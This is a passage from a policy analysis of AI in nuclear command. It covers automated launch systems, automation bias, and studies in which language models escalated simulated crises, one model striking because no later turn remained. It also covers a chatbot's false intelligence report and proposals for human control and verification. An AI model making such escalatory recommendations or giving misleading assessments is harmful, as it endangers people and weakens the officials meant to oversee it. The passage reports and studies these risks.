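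Even if the politicians' nine-point difference held in a real crisis, automating the threat could put both sides in far more danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO has a 50% chance of intervening despite a human-controlled threat, and that Putin would then fire 5% of the time. The risk of nuclear use is 2.5%. If automation lowers the chance of intervention to 41% but the system fires 90% of the time when NATO intervenes, the risk rises to about 37%. The chance of intervention would have to fall below 3% to bring the risk back to 2.5%.

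### Error, hacking, secrecy and two automated rivals

A hacker could make an automatic launch system fire by faking an attack, or stop it from retaliating by blocking its sensors or orders. An attacker able to block retaliation would have a new reason to strike first. False data can also mislead people in reserve command posts, but corrupting a program does not give a hacker control of the crew.

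Such a system can deter rivals only if they know it exists, but the more they know about its sensors and rules, the easier it is to deceive. Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. According to ABC News, when a journalist later described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Secrecy does less harm if the aim is to let a state's own leaders wait, because only they need to trust the system.

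Russia has not obviously gained from openly reminding the United States of its Dead Hand system. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, warned President Trump about the "legendary Dead Hand". Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”* recalls that Trump responded by sending two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas. The United States did not visibly back down, but Medvedev had not announced that anyone had activated an automatic launch, so the exchange is weak evidence of how a real commitment would work.

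The commitment argument fails most clearly when both sides act on it. In the game of chicken, if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Two states with automated launch systems could each announce a red line without realising that the other had already crossed it, and neither could concede late.

The risk of a mistaken launch also grows with time and with each added system. Suppose, for illustration, that each system had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. Over 50 years, one system would have about a 5% chance of a mistaken launch, and two would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. A mistaken launch by either side would set off the other's retaliation.

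### Other ways to survive a first strike

To survive a decapitation strike, a state needs weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in time, someone with the authority to use them and a way to send the order. The main remedies cover different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it protects | Who gives the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines at sea | Weapons | The leader, or a captain with written instructions | Orders may not get through, and instructions may not fit the situation |
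| Mobile or airborne command posts | Leaders and communications | The leader or a successor | Leaders must reach them in time |
| Pre-delegation | Authority | A chosen military commander | The commander may fire without good reason |
| Perimeter with a crew | Authority and communications | Officers in a command post | They may have little information beyond their instruments |
| Fully automatic retaliation | Authority | Nobody at the time of launch | Nobody can correct an error |

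Submarines alone cannot replace a dead president, but they remove most of the time pressure because they can wait for hours while surviving officials establish who is in charge. O'Brien suggests giving American captains a "letter of last resort", as in Britain, where the prime minister leaves sealed instructions in case an attack destroys the government. He would also restore mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, which would give a leader in flight more hours to decide.

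Pre-delegation means authorising officers in advance to fire under set conditions. Blair wrote that American commanders had held such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, for use if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but the American arrangement used officers in place of most of the machinery. In 1993 Blair presumed that the arrangement was still in place. He wanted the president to revoke it because it let soldiers start a nuclear strike without civilian approval.

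A state with several reserve posts would gain little by replacing these officers with a machine, whose one real advantage is that it removes the risk of officers refusing to launch. If three posts survive an attack and each crew has a 70% chance of obeying, at least one will launch about 97% of the time, provided the crews decide independently. In that case, full automation could raise the chance of retaliation by at most three percentage points, and speed is hardly needed once the attacker's warheads have landed.

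Automating a launch is most tempting for a small nuclear power that has no nuclear-armed submarines at sea and whose leader does not trust his generals. Such a leader may refuse to give commanders advance authority to launch, known as pre-delegation, because he fears a coup more than a software error. North Korea's law on "automatic" retaliation may reflect that fear.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces, to reduce the fear of decapitation, and a legally binding ban on automated launch. They concede that verifying a ban might be impossible, but think a ban would still make the consequences of cheating worse, as would warning in advance that any state caught building such a system would face sanctions. Stronger forces would help the state that fields them but would not discourage an aggressor that wants automation for blackmail.

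## Does a person in the loop keep real control?

A ban on automated launch would keep a person in the loop but would not ensure that they had good reasons for launching. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had described the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the report and found the mistake.

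People were involved at every step. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. One of CNN's sources said the incident "almost started a war", though that depends on how China would have responded. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. That supervision also stopped the operation, but only at the last moment.

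A person can have the authority to decide while software largely determines the outcome. This can happen when people trust the software too readily, have no time to check it, see only the information it passes on, choose among options it has framed, or can no longer judge without it. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside nuclear command, and some of it applies to nuclear decisions better than the rest.

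### Trusting the machine too much

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested automation bias with a simple flight simulator. Some volunteers monitored the instruments with help from a computer that was usually right, and others worked alone. When the computer failed to report an event that the instruments showed, those with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some volunteers also followed the computer's wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted them.

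The best-known military case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British military inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its classification. Other causes were the Tornado's identification signal, which was apparently not working, and the battery's poor communications with other units.

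The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that the Patriots rarely faced a real threat. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft, however, flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 batteries, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate could therefore cause disastrous mistakes, as it could in nuclear warning.

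A Patriot crew could fire based on one computer's classification. Before responding to a nuclear alarm, several commands normally have to agree that it is real and check it against a second kind of sensor, so an exact repeat of the Patriot error is unlikely. But an officer who has used a warning program for years and seen it be right in every exercise would have the same reason to trust it as the Patriot crew had to trust theirs. If every command uses that program, people at all of them may accept the same error.

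Too little trust in AI is also dangerous. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators may distrust AI completely and hesitate when speed is critical. A commander cannot fix excessive trust by telling officers to be more sceptical, because they would then doubt correct warnings too.

### Too little time to check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who said the army used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and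 said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those names would have been wrong. Checking that the target was a man could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male baker with the same name as a militant. The officers could reject any name, but the check gave them almost no information on which to base a rejection.

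American planners worked under similar pressure at the start of the war with Iran. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, cites a Bloomberg investigation that blamed the bombing of the school in Minab on outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI, specifically Palantir's targeting software, Maven. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours and had little time to double-check the list.

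Lavender is more relevant to the work that precedes a launch decision than to the decision itself. No president would approve a nuclear launch as casually as an officer approving his two-hundredth target of the day. But an analyst who sorts thousands of satellite images, or a planner who updates a long target list, could start approving the software's answers out of habit months before a crisis.

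A president deciding whether to launch would be just as short of time. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short. But nobody can check the AI's answer in so little time.

### Seeing only what the software passes on

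The Patriot crew at least knew that a computer had classified the aircraft. Officers who received the report on the Chinese ship may not have known that a chatbot had produced its central claim, because the report looked like the intelligence they usually trusted. Petrov's crew could check the 1983 alarm against satellite pictures, but someone who receives only a finished report has to ask for the evidence behind it, and has no reason to ask if the report looks normal.

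Clearer labelling would help, but people would also need to know what checks the label implied. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the US government, with no single standard for verifying the results.

Of the conventional cases, this one applies most directly to nuclear command. The false report concerned a nuclear programme and a nuclear-armed state, and nuclear commanders rely on much of the same intelligence as other officers. Officials had time to recheck the report before troops boarded the ship, but nobody would have time during a missile alarm to recheck a false report from the previous week.

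### Choosing from options that software has framed

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or giving anyone false information. In one example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

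Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end the war sooner without further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million, so twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't increase in proportion to the number of victims.

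The respondents later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but 40% now chose one of the two strikes, mostly the smaller one. The comparison made the difference in deaths easier to feel but also made killing 100,000 people look moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not by itself ensure that leaders gave enough weight to the suffering it describes.

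The experiment did not involve AI, and its respondents had no advisers and no responsibility for the result. But it shows that the options on a list can change a choice even when everything on the list is true. Military staff have always prepared such lists, including the president's black book. If software prepared them, their influence would be harder to examine. A president can ask a general why he left out a ceasefire, but a language model's answer to that question may not be the real reason.

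### Losing the skill to judge unaided

People who rely on software for a task may become worse at doing it themselves. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

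Warning officers may be more vulnerable than doctors to losing their skill. Doctors examine patients every week and can learn from the laboratory results, while officers have never seen a real nuclear attack and have to practise in exercises. If those exercises always include the new software, younger officers may never learn to assess the raw data. The loss would be hard to notice until the software failed, when officers would need the skill most. Most presidents have little skill in judging missile warnings to begin with, so they depend on the officers' skill.

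*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study, also discusses deskilling. It draws on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology about how AI and other commercial inventions could change the risk of nuclear use. The project grew out of conversations among the organisation's scientific advisers, who were concerned that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" because new technology can undermine the information on which people decide. That phrase is often the most useful summary of the problem, but it was a starting point for the interviews, and the study presents a range of views rather than a consensus.

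Shaw and colleagues focus particularly on attacks on the people in the loop. A phone can exchange as many as 200 fields of data with a cell tower, and brokers sell some of this information. An adversary could use AI to work out who holds a nuclear job and then send each person messages designed to deceive, harass or extort them. Because the messages would arrive on private phones, colleagues and security staff might never see them. Rules that require several people to act would limit the damage from one compromised officer, but an attacker who automates the messages could target hundreds of officers. Shaw and colleagues also list benefits of AI, including warning systems that leaders could trust more.

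### What a promise of human control leaves out

Saltini and Pan agree that a human should make the decision, but think that governments give too much weight to promising this. A false threat hallucinated by a model can spread from system to system before anyone notices, and a person who approves the final step may just pass on the error. There is also no simple way to verify that a state has kept its promise. They call the result an "illusion of safety" unless a state can show that its whole system keeps the risk of an accidental launch below a set limit.

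They treat the human check as one barrier among several, each with some chance of failing. Suppose a warning program produces ten false threats a year. Backup systems remove 99% of them, and officers catch 95% of the rest by comparing them with the original data. About one false threat would then reach the leadership every 200 years. If automation bias lowered the officers' success rate to 50%, about one would get through every 20 years, even though the state would still have a human in the loop.

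The example also shows a weakness in Saltini and Pan's proposal. Engineers may be able to measure how often a backup system fails, but nobody knows how often a frightened officer would catch an error during a real nuclear alarm. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational factors are hard to account for in risk assessment. Their criticism of the promise still holds, because a promise of human control gives even less information about how well the officers will perform.

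### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The human role matters less if the software gives good advice, so researchers have tested how language models behave in invented nuclear crises. The most discussed test is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London. He had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

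On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The others rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

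Payne assigned each option a number, such as 0 for returning to the start, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He gave the models only the descriptions, not the numbers. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

News reports differ on what the paper's most quoted figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives it as the share of games in which both sides signalled possible nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives it as the share with at least one limited ("tactical") nuclear strike. In the paper, both counts are 20 of 21 games, or 95%.

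Even the second count may slightly overstate the number of games with a nuclear strike. Payne includes every choice numbered 450 or higher, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities.

The figure is also a poor measure of how often the models made such choices, because one choice by one side is enough for a whole game to count. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes models launching strikes in 95% of scenarios, and AI Frontiers describes them reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Payne's tables list 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%.

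| Model | Games with a choice of 450 or higher | Games with a choice of 850 or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 2, through accidents | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself. The accidents come from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, and the rule changed both choices to all-out war.

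### Deadlines and unused concessions

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, it was so restrained that its opponents came to ignore its threats, and it chose 450 or higher in only one game of six. It did so in all eight games that ended after 12 to 20 turns. Near the end of one game that it was losing, it used a nuclear weapon after reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover". Claude and Gemini had both wrongly predicted from its earlier restraint that it would stay restrained.

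Payne suggests that safety training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this effect. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the side with more territory at the deadline would win everything, and in another, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, his result is a good reason not to rely on tests in calm conditions when choosing software for a crisis that may last ten minutes.

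None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of their choices. When one side chose 450 or higher, the other backed down on the next turn less than a fifth of the time.

### What the critics say

The rules may explain much of this. A side that conceded lost territory and got no reward such as a lasting peace, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would make allies defect or encourage new challengers. Edward Geist of RAND argued that the scoring seemed to reward whichever side was slightly ahead when nuclear war began, according to the website Uncrowned Armory. A government that won under this scoring might still have lost all its cities. The models may have been playing the game well rather than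 giving bad advice about a real crisis.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to the accident rule because accidents could only make an action more aggressive and began only once a side had reached the nuclear part of the ladder. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Jacobs misread this figure and wrote that the models had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning supported, when in fact the simulation had imposed them. The rule reflects a real danger, since a technical fault or disobedient officer can escalate a crisis, but real faults can also stop a missile from launching.

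The models also played leaders with assigned personalities. One leader was "unpredictable" and tolerated high risk, so some of the recklessness was part of the role. Payne did not have people play the same scenarios, so his results cannot show that the models escalated more than people would have. He cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but it tested older models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's study.

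Payne does not expect models to become leaders. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He worries that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. His worry is reasonable, but a model that plays an aggressive premier might give cautious advice when a real official asks it for a balanced list of options, and testing that requires a different experiment.

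### Models as advisers

A newer test, the *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*, comes closer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built it with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and sells AI products to governments. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 3, 2026) reports the results. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on crisis escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers gave these scenarios to eight leading models repeatedly and collected about 380,000 responses.

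In the scenarios on escalation, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. A military that chose between these models on price or speed would also be choosing how often it was advised to escalate, perhaps without knowing it. Results on one subject did not predict results on another, so a model whose advice seemed cautious in a crisis might not give cautious advice on arms control.

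The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions on average. The most consistent model did so for 72% and the least consistent for 25%. An official in a hurry would probably ask once, receive a confident recommendation and not find out that asking again might have produced a different one.

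The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This could reflect a stereotype, or a sensible judgement that a weaker state has fewer conventional options. Scale AI says the benchmark cannot distinguish between bias and real differences in the scenarios. An earlier test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that all eight models tested recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

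Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike raised or lowered the rate of nuclear choices by at most about eight percentage points, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Payne's deadlines had a much larger effect on GPT-5.2. The studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but the difference suggests that the rules of Payne's games, in which a player behind at the deadline lost, may have mattered more than urgent language.

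The benchmark still uses invented questions with prepared answers, and there is no correct answer to grade against. It measures what models recommend, not whether an official would follow the recommendation. To learn that, researchers would have to give some officials advice from AI and others advice from people, then compare their decisions.

Real leaders also have political reasons to reject advice. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites. He chose a naval blockade and later secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the crisis. Someone had to present that trade to him as a serious option. If an AI adviser treated concessions as Payne's simulated leaders did, a president would keep full authority to make such a trade, but the adviser might not include it among the options.

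## How could human control be defined and checked?

A promise of human control could guard against biased advice or a hidden error only if governments specified which launch steps it covers and what a person must do at each one. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no state had fully explained which actions must remain under human control.

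Governments have already published parts of the list they would need. India has said that a cabinet committee reviews its targeting strategy for retaliation and its procedures for each stage of alert and launch. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine mentions receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a conventional threat is. The United States describes how Strategic Command selects targets and how the defence secretary approves nuclear plans. Each government could specify, for every entry on its own list, what software may do and what a person must do.

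### Competing definitions

Most existing definitions come from talks that began in 2014 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to keep significant control over both functions. According to a 2024 UN report on governments' views, operators should know enough about the weapon and the situation to obey international law, and should be able to limit the weapon's targets and where and how long it is used, change its mission, and switch it off.

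The United States mostly avoids the word "control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It argues that a commander may have no contact with a weapon between launch and impact, so "in the loop" suggests more supervision than is possible. Britain says the right degree of involvement depends on the weapon and how a commander uses it. France emphasises clear chains of responsibility, and Pakistan wants each country to have a body that can investigate failures and provide redress. Russia rejects attempts to define forms or degrees of human involvement.

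These definitions would apply differently to an officer who receives a missile warning from an AI system. Under the UN list, she would need to understand the system's limits and be able to switch it off. The French approach would make a named officer answerable for the assessment, even if she had no way to judge it. The Red Cross standard would not apply to her, because she is not selecting or attacking a target. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so any control over a nuclear strike has to come before launch.

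American policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but sets a looser standard for conventional ones. The looser standard still affects nuclear commanders, because they also use conventional intelligence. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most serious risk may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with authority over the weapons. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants people to distinguish nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority, from the hardware and software that support it, because AI can affect the two in very different ways.

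Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recount that an American draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 included human control of nuclear use, but the version launched that November did not. American officials said the subject needed "much more discussion". Officials from non-nuclear states have said privately that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Drafters could respond by stating that the rule does not imply that any nuclear use is lawful.

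The most recent high-level statements still describe human control differently. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that "SI" (superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI) makes, and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's Xinhua news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control. In Bessent's version, AI makes the decision and a person is only involved. He may have been speaking loosely in a television interview, but a joint text would have to settle the difference.

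### From a principle to requirements

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article in its magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that human launch authority will mean something in a world with AI only if cooperative security agreements turn the political principle into operational safeguards. Lin also wants specific safeguards but expects little from agreements between rivals. His five principles put most of the work on each state:

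1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" to "in the loop", because it makes officials ask what the person is there to do. He wants decision-makers capable of compassion and mercy, and thinks people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to decide.
2. Nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the country's forces and doctrine. The same warning program is more dangerous in a state that plans to launch on warning.
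3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in this field, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing uses that meet more of his six conditions, such as low stakes and time for review.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It could flag warning signs in the continuous vetting of people with nuclear jobs, for a person to review, or help to recognise who is asking for access to a weapon.

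Lin's principles help a government decide where to use AI, but they do not cover what the leader must be able to do during an alert. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, sets minimum conditions for that. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The Pugwash consultation in Rome had set similar conditions two weeks earlier, but its published summary did not stress that leaders must know which assessments came from AI.

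Britain, France and the United States have already accepted part of the condition about time. Their 2022 working paper, as Su and colleagues point out, supported procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis, though it did not specify how many minutes would be sufficient.

### A missile alert with ten minutes to decide

A hypothetical case shows what these requirements would mean in practice. A neural network classifies several bright spots on an infrared satellite image as twelve missile launches. A second program combines the image with radar data, and a language model writes a summary for the leader containing the line "attack, 96% confidence". The leader has ten minutes to give the order if he wants to fire before the warheads land.

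| Step | Compliance | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, months earlier | Testers insert false alerts into drills and record how many the officers catch | Officers practise only with software that is always right |
| Warning officers assess the alert | A team that has not seen the programs' answer examines data straight from the sensors | Everyone works from the same merged picture |
| The commander briefs the leader | She says which findings come from AI and what the 96% measures | She reads out the figure as the command's own judgement |
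| The leader challenges the assessment | Someone can answer from independent evidence before time runs out | Only the software can answer, or the answer takes fifteen minutes |
| The leader considers options | Staff say which options the software wrote, and include waiting and calling the rival | The leader picks from a list that software has ranked |
| The leader decides | Nothing happens unless he gives an order, and he can reject the assessment on his own authority | The system treats his silence as consent |
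| Crews carry out the order | People check the order and launch the missiles | Software passes the order straight to the missiles |

A state could fail to maintain human control at every step except the leader's own decision and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made. The longer British, French and American wording covers most of the other steps.

Telling the leader that an assessment comes from AI is less useful if software has processed everything on the screen, because the label then applies to all of it. The commander should also say what evidence would remain if the programs were wrong, so that the leader knows what he would be relying on. For example, she might say that without the programs she has some bright spots on one satellite image and no radar track.

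A second team also needs a separate source of data. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation supplies the same data as a real attack. That is true of a system connected to the same data stream as NORAD's displays, but a system connected directly to the sensors would have received no data showing an attack.

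Time is the hardest condition to meet. If a leader has ten minutes to decide, and the briefing takes two, the independent check five and the discussion of options two, one minute is left to think. If the check takes twelve minutes, the leader cannot use the right to challenge the assessment. Officers could start the check before the leader joins the call, which might save a few minutes. Giving up launch on warning would remove the deadline. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends de-alerting, which lengthens the time needed to prepare a launch.

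Drills could provide some evidence of whether officers catch errors. But even if a team caught every false alert in 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Officers who suspect a drill may also be calmer, or less careful, than they would be during a real alarm.

Checking the options given to commanders may be harder than checking the warning of an attack, because no sensor can detect an option that was left out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options written by algorithms that neglect more creative responses. A simple rule could require every list to include a way to delay.

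### Why rivals cannot easily check

A government could test its own officers against this table, but a foreign government could check very little of it. Lin explains that past arms control dealt mostly with visible things, such as missile silos and submarines under construction, which satellites can photograph. AI development takes place indoors and is mostly for civilian purposes. Even an inspector standing beside a computer would need to see the code it was running, and the computer's owner could disguise the code's purpose.

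Software can also change after inspectors leave. They could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching fingerprint on their next visit would show that the file was the same, but not whether the owner had run a different program in between or connected a second computer that the inspectors never saw. Banning all changes would be unsafe, because engineers have to repair faults and close security holes.

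Even if a neural network's file has not changed, an inspector can learn little from it about how the program will behave. What the officers do is even harder to check, because a state could leave the software unchanged and tell them to stop questioning its output.

Secrecy would prevent most inspections from starting, because nuclear command is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A rival that learned how a program recognises missiles could design signals to fool it, and one that learned how orders reach submarines could plan to block them. A government might therefore refuse inspectors even if it were keeping its promise.

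Lin concludes that states should not rely on agreements to give up AI in their nuclear systems. His argument is strongest for AI that threatens another country's forces, for example by locating its submarines, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. A state that secretly removed people from its own launch decisions would gain some speed but run a greater risk of starting a war by mistake. That risk gives it a reason to keep a promise of human control, so the promise can be useful without inspections, although it will not reassure a rival that already suspects cheating.

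### Declarations and bans

The simplest instrument is a national declaration. Seven nuclear-armed states have already promised human control in some form. Su and colleagues suggest that governments go further and publish their strategies for integrating AI into nuclear forces. For instance, a declaration could say that a second team must examine the sensor data, without naming any equipment. Outsiders could not verify compliance, but legislators and officers could hold the government to it. However, no nuclear-armed state voted for the 2025 UN resolution that urged nuclear-armed states to publish such policies.

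A joint P5 statement would put the same promise in one text. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp proposed in War on the Rocks in 2024 that Russia and China join the commitment Britain, France and the United States had made. Su and colleagues think all five broadly accept the principle as an unwritten norm. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends that the P5 discuss how warning systems should treat AI-generated assessments and how governments should tell each other about incidents.

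Russia is the most obvious obstacle to a joint statement, because it opposed the AI passage at the 2026 NPT review conference. China might also resist the words "informing and executing". A text acceptable to all five would probably resemble the short sentence of 2024 and be just as hard to verify. It would also leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Still, it would give each government grounds to ask the others what they meant by it.

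Bans on particular functions would change more. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which no state is thought to have in operation. They note that the ban might have to cover every drone or other craft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise escape it by calling its system conventional. Russia has the most obvious reason to resist, as it is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. A satellite might photograph a large drone in port, but the image would not show whether the drone's software waits for a person's approval. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to stop the government from spending money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

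Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running US-China dialogue, have proposed limits on cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would also ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A country that discovered a cyberattack might be unable to tell whether a person had ordered it or an AI system had exceeded its instructions.

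The Rome Declaration contains the broadest proposal for a ban. Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War adopted it on July 16, 2026. More than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, but the declaration is a nonbinding appeal to governments. Besides a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI, it calls for nuclear disarmament, meaningful human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. A treaty would take years to negotiate and face all the verification problems described above. Fail-safe reviews are more practical because a government can begin one without waiting for others.

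### Fail-safe reviews and testing standards

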